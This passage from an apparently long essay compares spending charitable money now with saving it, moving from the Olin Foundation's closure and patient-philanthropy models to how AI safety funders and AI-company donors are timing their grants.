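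Schambra gives the foundations credit mainly for reviving the study of the American founders, including the *Federalist Papers* and the Constitution. He thinks nobody else would have paid for that, whereas rich business people would have funded economic arguments for free markets anyway. If he is right, law and economics, Olin's biggest investment, was the one other donors could most easily have replaced. But business donors had paid for the law firms that Horowitz ridiculed, so they might not have spent decades supporting professors. And liberalism's troubles in the 1960s can't explain why conservatives had a network of trained lawyers ready when Trump needed judges in 2017.

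Some of Olin's successes owed little to its closing date. In 1982 a permanent foundation with Olin's $50 million could have spent $2.5 million a year at a 5 percent payout, and the first Federalist Society grant would have taken less than 1 percent of that. Murray's grant was almost as small. Law and economics, however, cost about $2.6 million a year from 1977 to 2002, roughly half of what a 5 percent payout would have provided even at the foundation's peak in 1986. Without the decision to close, Olin could have built some of the law and economics centres, but it could not have built all of them while also funding its think tanks, magazines and fellowships.

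Piereson says the rising stock market that multiplied Olin's money also created other rich donors to conservative causes. The politics of the time also helped, because Reagan was in the White House and scholars who disliked the changes on campus were looking for support. A foundation that spent the same sums in the 1960s would probably have found fewer people worth funding.

Olin's grantees needed other funders to stay open most of all, and the closure did not do much damage to the cause partly because some did. *National Review* predicted in 2001 that the closure would leave "a big black hole" in conservative philanthropy. The concern was reasonable, since Piereson estimated in 2005 that the main conservative foundations together spent $100 million a year, of which Olin supplied up to $20 million. But Bradley and Scaife kept giving, and Searle came to give about $20 million a year, as much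 as Olin had before adjusting for inflation.

Searle has now closed as well. Piereson expected more donors to imitate Olin and thinks the hostility that conservative giving attracts deters many of them. He helps run the Thomas W. Smith Foundation, which supports writers and academic programmes at George Mason University, among others. He estimates that it spends perhaps $10 million a year, about half of what Searle was giving.

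## Whether to spend now or later, in numbers

Olin's trustees could have kept the endowment invested and eventually given away far more, provided that their successors stayed loyal and the argument over free enterprise was still open. A donor facing the same choice can weigh growth, loyalty and time against each other with fairly simple arithmetic. Much of the recent work on this comes from funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. They expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and some expect it within a few years, so money they save may come too late to matter.

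### Adding drift to the sum

Suppose a donor can either spend a sum today or invest it for *t* years and spend it then. Relative to spending today, waiting is worth

*value of waiting = ((1 + r)(1 − h)(1 − d))ᵗ × m*

Here *r* is the yearly investment return after inflation, and *h* is the yearly chance that the contest ends before the donor spends anything, either because one side wins for good or because transformative AI arrives. The yearly chance of losing the money to drift is *d*, and *m* is what a dollar achieves at the end of the wait relative to what it achieves now. A result above 1 favours waiting.

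The formula does not discount a benefit merely for coming later. According to *When Time Isn't Money*, McKinsey consultants applied such a discount when they argued for higher foundation payouts, borrowing the "time value of money" from corporate finance.

The table shows a five-year wait with *m* at 1, so that a dollar achieves as much later as it does now.

| Return (*r*) | Chance the contest ends each year (*h*) | No drift | 3% drift a year |
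|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5% | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| 7% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.65 | 1.41 |

In the first row, drift reverses the answer. Without it, waiting is 9 percent better than spending now, but any drift rate above about 1.6 percent a year makes waiting worse. In the second row, the donor should spend now with or without drift. If the contest has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, there is an even chance that it will be over within about 13 years. At 15 percent, that falls to a little more than four years.

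Drift of 3 percent a year reduces the value of waiting by 14 percent after five years and 53 percent after 25. It can therefore determine whether a cause that will last for decades should spend now or later, but it matters little to a donor who has only a few years to act.

The third row describes someone who holds fast-rising shares in AI companies. With a 30 percent return and no drift, waiting achieves more unless *m* is below 0.61, meaning that a dollar spent in five years would achieve less than 61 cents spent today.

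The 3 percent drift rate is invented, because nobody has measured one. Galle found that payout rates fell after donors died, but that is a one-off change in spending and doesn't convert into a yearly chance of drift. The formula also counts drifted money as worthless, which is usually too harsh. If drifted money still did half as much good by the donor's standards, the 0.93 in the first row would become 1.01.

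### Philip Trammell's case for waiting

Over very long periods, investment growth can far exceed the other terms. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $130,000 in a century and $17 million in two. Philip Trammell, then an economics researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that donors should therefore consider waiting longer than a human lifetime to spend. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) discussed the argument and the main objections with him in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you…*.

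Waiting lets a donor's money compound, but doing good may also become more expensive. Trammell argues that its cost normally rises more slowly than investments grow, because most people are impatient. Suppose shares return 6 percent a year, while rising incomes make it 4 percent more expensive each year to improve someone's life by a given amount. Investors who accept those terms must value their own welfare next year about 2 percent less than their welfare today. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can therefore do about 2 percent more good for each year of waiting. Land prices reflect the same impatience. Trammell reports that a hundred-year lease costs about 90 percent as much as owning the land outright, so a patient buyer can get the use of the land after the first century for the remaining 10 percent.

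As an extreme example, Trammell compares giving to the world's poorest people today with a deliberately poor use of money: giving it to investors in rich countries 279 years from now. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and the fund grows by 4.4 percent, those investors will be 250 times richer than investors today, but the fund will be 165,000 times larger. He calculates that the later gift would then do more good. This assumes that extra money always improves people's lives at least a little, however rich they become.

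Drift weakens the result quickly. In this example the fund outgrows incomes by about 2.3 percent a year, so a drift rate higher than that removes the advantage. A rate of 0.5 percent lengthens the wait from 279 years to about 355, and a rate of 2 percent to more than 2,000. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* uses historical data instead, comparing a 5.2 percent real return on global shares with income growth of 2.62 percent among the world's poorest. A drift rate of about 2.5 percent would cancel that advantage too. Trammell accepts that his argument fails if drift exceeds the rate at which other people are impatient.

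He gives two further reasons for waiting. Later donors will know more, just as today's donors know about germs and malaria nets, which nobody did 200 years ago. It would also be a coincidence if money could do the most good right now. In a reply to readers of *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, he estimated that a patient donor to a narrow cause should start spending after about fifty years if the cause has one other funder, equally large but with ordinary impatience. For raising living standards in general, the wait might be a thousand years, though he conceded that the fund would probably not last that long.

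In politics, a fund's size relative to its rivals matters more than its absolute size. A fund that grows 7 percent a year for 200 years becomes about 750,000 times larger, but if it outgrows the world's wealth by only 2 percent a year, its share of that wealth grows about 52-fold. That is still a large gain, but the dispute an ideological donor wanted to influence may have ended long before then.

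*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* raises a simpler objection, that recipients can invest too. If poor people received $10 billion today and earned 7 percent on it, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126, without any foundation having to survive for a century. This objection applies to gifts of cash, but a campaign that needs its money this year can't invest it.

Trammell makes a large exception for AI. If transformative AI is coming within about a decade, he agrees that donors have an important but brief chance to spend now. If it is further off, he thinks it is unclear whether they should spend now or later, partly because advanced AI might raise investment returns or help institutions keep to their founders' values.

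### How long charitable funds survive

Trammell's case depends on funds lasting. He put the combined rate of drift and confiscation at a "very tentative" 0.5 percent a year, which implies an average life of about 200 years. He based this on what he called a cursory look at institutions that had clear values and were meant to last, leaving out family trusts, which had done badly. Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of donations, also used about 0.5 percent in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, based on how often nations cease to exist.

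A reader of Dickens's article objected that an institution can survive by changing its values, as the Catholic Church has done since the eleventh century. Trammell's own examples include medieval religious orders that took vows of poverty but had palaces two hundred years later. Reformers broke away to restore the original ideals, but the old orders kept the money.

Waqfs, the charitable trusts of Islamic law, are evidence for both sides. Trammell recalls that they came to own roughly 10 to 30 percent of Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Persia, and often carried out their founders' wishes for a long time. Most eventually lost their property to governments or war. Their size may have made confiscation more likely, in which case *d* would rise as a fund grew.

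Sceptics add that nearly all founders of temples, monasteries and waqfs meant them to last for ever, and that very few have. Trammell replies that these failures were not independent. Suppose each year brings a 0.5 percent chance of a conquest that destroys every fund in a region. The chance that any fund survives a thousand years is then 0.7 percent, whether the region has one fund or a billion. A region with no survivors is therefore compatible with a low yearly rate of destruction. Trammell is right about the statistics, but linked failures also mean that the historical record contains fewer separate tests than it seems to, and the true rate could easily be several times higher.

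Drift of 0.5 percent a year hardly affects a five-year wait, lowering the 1.09 in the table only to 1.06. For individual donors who merely intend to give later, the discussion of Dickens's article mentions a loss of commitment of around 10 percent a year, which would lower 1.09 to 0.64.

### Two models of spending on AI safety

The formula compares spending everything now with spending everything later, but a real funder can spread its grants over many years. Dickens modeled this choice in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* AI timelines are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, will arrive. In his model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If they have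 funded too little research by then, humanity goes extinct. Otherwise, they can spend what is left on other good things.

Surveys at the time put the odds of AGI by about 2050 at 50 percent, and on that assumption the donors' best spending rate peaked at 3 percent a year. If the odds were even within ten years, the best rate was 5 percent a year for the first decade. If they were even within a century, it was best to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year.

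The low rates depend heavily on the value Dickens gave to money left over after AGI. In an earlier version of the model, that money had no value, and the modelled donors spent much larger shares, sometimes everything at once. Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. His donors therefore had less reason to start early than real donors, who first need to train people and build organisations.

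Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, divided spending between research and influence over AI developers. Both lose value with time in their model, and influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so early spending achieves little, spending in the middle achieves a lot, and the gains then level off. These were the best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as yearly shares of the funder's capital:

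| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The bottom row has the widest range because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, a funder with plenty of time should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years has to try at once. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that the AI risk community was then spending at most 3 percent. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39 percent (in relative terms) in the medium case with a 2030 date, but by less than 2 percent in the hard case with a 2050 date.

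The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The pair say its biggest weakness is that it largely ignores safety research that other people would pay for. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI. When Cook later ran the model with uncertainty about nearly every input, the best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6 percent. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards.

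Their guess about investment growth soon looked too high. They assumed that the money would at first grow by 20 percent a year, based on the recent record of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. More than half of the movement's estimated wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt 18 days after the article appeared, which shows that money held for later can be lost for reasons other than mission drift.

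### Forecasts that differ by decades

Both models are now mainly of historical interest, because their results depend so much on when AGI arrives. When Cook and Corlouer consulted the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2022, its median date was 2040, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 25% chance after 2072. In January 2026 Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, considered scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Some donors now plan around 2029. These dates differ partly because the definitions differ, since automated AI research could arrive well before AI that transforms the whole economy.

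The next table converts dates into values of *h*, counting from the end of 2026 and assuming the same chance every year. It again shows the value of waiting five years with *m* at 1.

| Even odds by the end of | Yearly chance (*h*) | 7% return, no drift | 7% return, 3% drift | 30% return, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20.6% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 1.17 |
| 2035 | 7.4% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 2.53 |
| 2040 | 4.8% | 1.10 | 0.94 | 2.90 |
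| 2045 | 3.6% | 1.17 | 1.00 | 3.09 |
| 2050 | 2.8% | 1.21 | 1.04 | 3.21 |

With ordinary investments and no mission drift, donors should spend now if their median forecast for transformative AI is before about 2037, and wait if it is later. Drift of 3 percent a year moves that cutoff to about 2045, so it changes the decision only for donors whose median forecast falls between the two dates. For a donor earning 30 percent on investments, the cutoff is mid-2029.

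### Where money has most leverage

Even donors who think short timelines are likely may not do the most good by preparing for them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, the good that a given effort would do if it happened. Forethought argues that longer timelines give funders time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem better. These advantages weigh against the reasons people often give for assuming that leverage is highest when time is short, which are that fewer others are working on the problem and the risk is greater.

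It also argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of its researchers estimated the chances that the world would avoid other disasters, such as a small group seizing power, a pandemic or a great-power war, and that the people in charge would have good values. By one researcher's estimates, a future without a takeover was worth 29 percent more if automated AI research came in 2035 rather than 2027, and by the other's it was worth 54 percent more. Both gave lower values to 2045, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

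On these numbers, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start today may well be able to reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario. It doubts that funders can, because new projects could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars in so short a time, and it advises them to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways should perhaps focus on 2045.

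The estimates are very rough, and the researchers say that on another day they might have rated the 2027 scenario highest. Donors also have to multiply leverage by probability, so a donor who thinks 2027 three times as likely as 2035 should still prepare for 2027, even if money does one and a half times as much good in the 2035 scenario. But the argument undermines the assumption that a dollar always achieves less as AGI approaches. If there are too few good projects today, *m* could be above 1 for several years.

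### When every AI investor gets richer

Forethought senior researchers William MacAskill and Tom Davidson go further in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about early-stage research. They think that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply money 10 to 100 times by investing. If tenfold growth took five years, the formula with *h* at 15 percent would give 4.4, and waiting would be better unless *m* fell below 0.23. They also think donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI, so they don't treat AGI as a deadline. If they are right, *h* should count only the chance that money stops being useful, which could be much lower than the chance that AGI arrives.

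*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply published by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, disputes both the deadline and *m*. It reports that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might give 5 percent of its budget before the end of 2029, and recommends 30 to 50 percent instead. New organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, so grants made now create better opportunities later. The reply also points out that other donors who expect transformative AI already own AI shares. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding. If everybody waits until their shares have risen tenfold, the same donor will have $10 billion in a field receiving $1 trillion a year, and will supply only 1 percent.

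That example assumes that influence depends on a donor's share of total spending. This is reasonable for an election, where one side's spending offsets the other's, but less so for research, which remains useful however much other people spend. Donors may also choose better after waiting. In a discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one reader gave an invented example in which $1 for a favourite project today is worth as much as $1.70 for the same project in a year. If the donor could give the later money to any project, $1.40 would be enough, because they may have found a better one by then. That raises *m* for a one-year wait from 0.59 to 0.71.

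High returns and a low *m* are likely to occur together, though. Suppose a donor's shares rise by 30 percent a year for five years, to 3.7 times their original value, and other donors' spending grows by the same factor. If influence depends on a donor's share of total spending, *m* falls to 0.27, which cancels the investment gain, and the 1.65 in the first table becomes 0.44. Cook and Corlouer make a milder assumption about research, in which doubling spending produces 1.23 times as much progress. That would make *m* about 0.40 and waiting worth 0.66, which still favours spending now.

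Both calculations assume that the other donors will spend their gains. One reader of the article on selling shares doubted this, arguing that existing funders could already give perhaps ten times as much, but that caution and a lack of grantmaking skill hold them back. If AI fortunes grow but their owners still hesitate to give, *m* could stay near 1, and a donor who waited would have more money and little competition.

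## How AI safety funders are choosing

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, is now spending much faster than it did two years ago. Called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, it researches causes and advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The founders and staff of AI companies now own shares worth many times that couple's fortune. Many have promised to give away a large part of this wealth, but most cannot sell their shares yet, and few have said when they will give or to whom.

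### Good Ventures speeds up

Good Ventures has distributed more than $5 billion since 2011. In *A Letter From Our Founders*, Moskovitz and Tuna write that they wanted from the start to give away the vast majority of their wealth, and will continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". Coacci reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that they aim to donate as much as they can as quickly as they can. Both statements suggest they intend to spend most of the money in their lifetimes rather than leave an endowment to later trustees. But their letter gives no closing date, so their commitment is weaker than that of Gates, who set a 2045 deadline.

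The sums below come from Coefficient Giving's late 2026 update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The AI column covers technical safety research, security, and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field).

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | More than $150 million so far |

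In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. If he had to choose, he preferred to help build organisations that could use far more money in 2027 and 2028.

Coefficient gives two reasons for the hurry. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, partly because AI has improved quickly at programming and the leading companies' revenue has grown fast. They also expect new donors to enter the field, and they want organisations to be big enough by then to use the money well. Hiring and planning take time, so Coefficient thinks an organisation gains more from money today than from money in two years.

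To move faster, Coefficient shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation about his plan for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Grants have also grown. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. One of them, for $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who might start ambitious safety organisations.

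One of the funder's AI teams, led by Claire Zabel, plans for transformative AI within the next few years. The others each cover a subject and prepare for a range of dates. The head of the programme thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

The couple's overall rate of giving also looks like a hedge. They have about $20 billion, half of it in the foundation, according to Coacci's figures. If they now give $1.5 billion a year to all their causes, as Coefficient's totals roughly suggest, and earn 7 percent after inflation, the money would last about 40 years, until they were in their early eighties. To spend it all in five years, they would have to give nearly $4.9 billion a year. Donors who were certain that AI would make their money useless by the early 2030s would therefore give about three times as much, if they could find enough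 good projects.

### Fortunes in AI shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. About half of its employees have joined a scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for every share they pledge. Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its stock into a new Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

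Anthropic's investor filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The founders must hold most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and some will then use donor-advised funds, which have no payout requirement.

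Anthropic's founders do not need to keep most of their shares to keep their votes. The seven of them jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) points out that a founder could give away 98 percent of their own stake and still help decide how to cast that vote. The Ford family similarly kept control of its company by giving its foundation non-voting shares.

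Unlike the wealth of Anthropic's donors, the OpenAI Foundation's fortune is already held by a charity. At the end of 2025, the foundation had $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion of rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) notes that it can also appoint OpenAI's board.

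The OpenAI Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025 percent of its assets. A 5 percent payout would have been more than $8 billion. Its giving has since sped up. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026), relaying a New York Times report, says the foundation approved $1 billion over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million of it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would first commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work on protecting society from AI's risks. That is still only about 15 percent of what the foundation owns.

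| Source of money | Approximate size | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and its founders | $20 billion | Now |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced |
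| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Now, though most of it is in unlisted shares |

None of these donors appears to have set a closing date. The value of their pledges changes with share prices. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's shares closed their third day of trading at $87.64, about 5.6 percent above the listing price. At that price, the founders' pledges would be worth about $118 billion.

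Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic says it will keep doing safety research inside the company and wants the Public Benefit Fund to enable other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers whose jobs AI affects. Employees may prefer global health or animal welfare. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the amount would be nearly twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

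The money may also be slow to arrive. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of "extreme peril" around AI to make these donors act more urgently. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, thinks Anthropic's founders will eventually keep their promises, but says very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy.

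### Giving before the new money arrives

A donor with modest savings can give during the delay. Eleven months before the listing, Jeff Kaufman (2025) argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that people who shared the outlook of Anthropic's likely donors should give more right away. Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, usually donates half his income, and that December he was considering giving from his savings as well.

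In Kaufman's example, he has $200,000 to give and expects everyone else to give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits his money evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Moving the second $100,000 forward raises this year's budget by 9 percent and lowers next year's by only 1 percent. If each percentage increase in a budget does about the same amount of good, that $100,000 achieves almost nine times as much this year as it would next year. It may achieve even more if the charity uses it to hire and plan for the larger sums to come. Kaufman regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, before Coefficient started funding it.

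Some readers doubted that the money would ever come. One gave a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would never list its shares. Anthropic listed about seven months before the median date on the prediction market Kaufman had quoted, although most of the wealth is still inaccessible.

Another reader's objection has held up better. If the largest funders saw the new money coming, they should already have moved their own grants forward until an extra dollar did as much good in one year as in the next. Small donors would then gain little by giving early. Coefficient's later expansion suggests that it had not moved enough of its grants forward in 2025, so Kaufman was probably right at the time. But the expansion also reduces the advantage of giving early. If others gave $3 million this year instead of $1 million, his $100,000 would add about 3 percent to the budget. That is still more than 1 percent,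 but it is a much weaker reason to spend down savings.

His argument also applies only to causes that the new donors will fund. A reader pointed out that Anthropic's listing probably won't help Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. Its donors therefore can't expect a large increase in funding next year, and have to decide when to give on other grounds, such as how soon transformative AI may arrive.

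### Too few people to choose the grants

Coefficient's biggest constraint is staff time. Berger says its few grantmakers have to choose between expanding grants to existing organisations and helping to create new ones. New organisations take far more work per dollar at first, though he thinks they can produce better results later. Coefficient also has trouble hiring, because some of the people it wants could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company and think that would do about as much good.

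In 2025 its technical AI safety team gave $157 million in more than 200 grants, so the average grant was under $800,000. Giving away $1 billion would take over 1,250 grants of that size, but only 50 grants of $20 million. The very large grants of 2026 are partly a way to give more without adding staff.

A funder short of grantmakers can still spend more by giving larger grants to organisations it knows. Coefficient has done some of this. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Epoch grant is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years. But larger grants to familiar groups don't support an idea that nobody has yet started an organisation to pursue, and finding a founder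 for one takes months of somebody's time.

New donors will have even less experience. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Kat Rosqueta of the University of Pennsylvania describes an "ignorance gap" between knowing one's own corner of the technology industry and understanding the problems that charities work on. Piereson worried that the Olin Foundation's trustees would make careless "windfall" gifts at the end of the foundation's life, and new donors could make the same mistake at the start of their philanthropy.

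Funders can estimate how much value a grant loses through delay. Suppose transformative AI has even odds of arriving by the end of 2029, and a grant is worthless if it comes too late. Six more months of investigation would then reduce the grant's expected value by about 11 percent, before counting any investment returns. The investigation would be worthwhile only if it had better than about a one in nine chance of preventing a total waste. It could plausibly meet that threshold for an unknown applicant but probably not for a well-known one, which supports approving people with strong records quickly and checking everyone else more slowly. The calculation leaves out the risk that a grant does harm, which justifies more caution.

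### The case for a reserve

The collapse of FTX in 2022 is the example that AI safety organisations remember best. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had promised them grants, and the exchange's bankruptcy put even the money they had already received at risk. Kaufman told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic's employees would not carry the same danger, because the employees earned their shares legitimately and nobody could claw the donations back. He is right about gifts already made, but future gifts would still shrink if the shares fell.

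Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. A donor who had promised three years of grants based on the opening price would have lost more than a fifth of the money before making the first payment. The simplest protection is to sell enough shares to cover existing promises and hold the proceeds in something safer, as Olin's trustees did with bonds. Grantees can protect themselves too. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that groups close to effective altruism have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

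A reserve for opportunities that don't exist yet is harder to justify. If advanced AI doesn't arrive until the 2040s, funders will be glad they kept a good deal of money for researchers and policies that nobody can name today, but if it arrives in 2029, most of that money will have been wasted. But a serious accident could also make governments suddenly willing to act quickly, and a funder that had already committed everything could not pay for the experts those governments would need. This reserve is useful only if the funder can spend it within weeks, which again requires experienced grantmakers with time to work on it.

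### Lessons from older movements

AI safety funders began studying movements like Olin's nearly a decade ago. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked at how donors had built up young fields of research and advocacy. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI in 2016, when very few people worked on it.

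He concluded that most of the obvious methods have been tried before and often work. Donors who want to build an academic field can pay for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, much as Olin did for law and economics. He admired the small group of funders behind the conservative legal movement for criticising their own strategy and changing it. He also thought the spread of free-market ideas showed that decades of investment in scholarship could succeed, but warned that the method might not work as well for ideas that don't benefit rich companies and their owners.

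Time is the obvious difference. Olin's trustees had 23 years after his death, and the Federalist Society needed about 20 to reach full strength, because law students who joined in the 1980s had to become experienced lawyers before a president could make them judges. A funder who expects transformative AI in five years can't rely on a strategy that slow.

AI safety is no longer a new field, however. Good Ventures' adviser has funded it since 2015, and some of its early grants resemble Olin's $20,000 grant for a students' conference. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. The first class had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The better comparison is therefore with a foundation that has had ten years to find its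 grantees and must now decide how quickly to spend the rest of its money.

Olin's trustees grew reluctant to start new programmes as the foundation's closing date approached, whereas Coefficient is starting more. Coefficient's approach makes sense if a research organisation can hire trained people and buy computing power within months, which is plausible, or if AI takes longer to arrive than Coefficient fears. It makes less sense for work that depends on changing a profession's beliefs.

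Muehlhauser's study of bioethics suggests that funders can sometimes help establish a new field fairly fast. Philanthropists helped fund the first research centres around 1970, when new treatments and medical scandals were raising questions that the American medical profession preferred to avoid. When courts and government commissions wanted experts, the new centres could supply them. In 1972, no medical school that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did the obvious things and "got lucky", and even so, their success took more than ten years.

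Two of his cases suggest that going straight to the public is risky. Early supporters of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. The hostility that followed may have stunted both fields.

AI safety funders have also already faced the problem of grantees changing. Good Ventures' founders gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Eight years later, OpenAI became a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. Comparable doubts about Olin's grantees took decades to arise. A donor can't correct this kind of change by closing early or by staying open forever.

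### Donors who own the companies

Olin feared what strangers would do with his money after he died. AI donors are mostly young and plan to give while they are alive, so that danger is small for now. But their own goals may drift, because their wealth rises with the success of AI companies, and some grant applicants want to slow those companies down.

Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict. If a strict new law cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent from its listing price, the founders' pledges would be worth about $11 billion less. That is more than the roughly $8 billion Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014. Even a founder who intended to keep nothing would have a charitable reason to oppose the law, since they could sincerely believe that the lost donations would have done more good than the law would.

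Critics expect this to shape what the new donors fund. Transformer quotes a prediction from an online forum that donors inside the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also suggests that much of the money could go to research and evaluations that make Anthropic look responsible, and little to groups that want far stronger limits on AI, such as PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

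The personal ties between the funders and Anthropic are close. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky led the work on the company's latest safety policy, which recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. He has also written that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kind of nonprofits that might do these reviews.

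Donors and grantees have taken some precautions. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, which Coacci values at $500 million, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, although the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Coefficient has admitted that it supplies a large share of the field's funding and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

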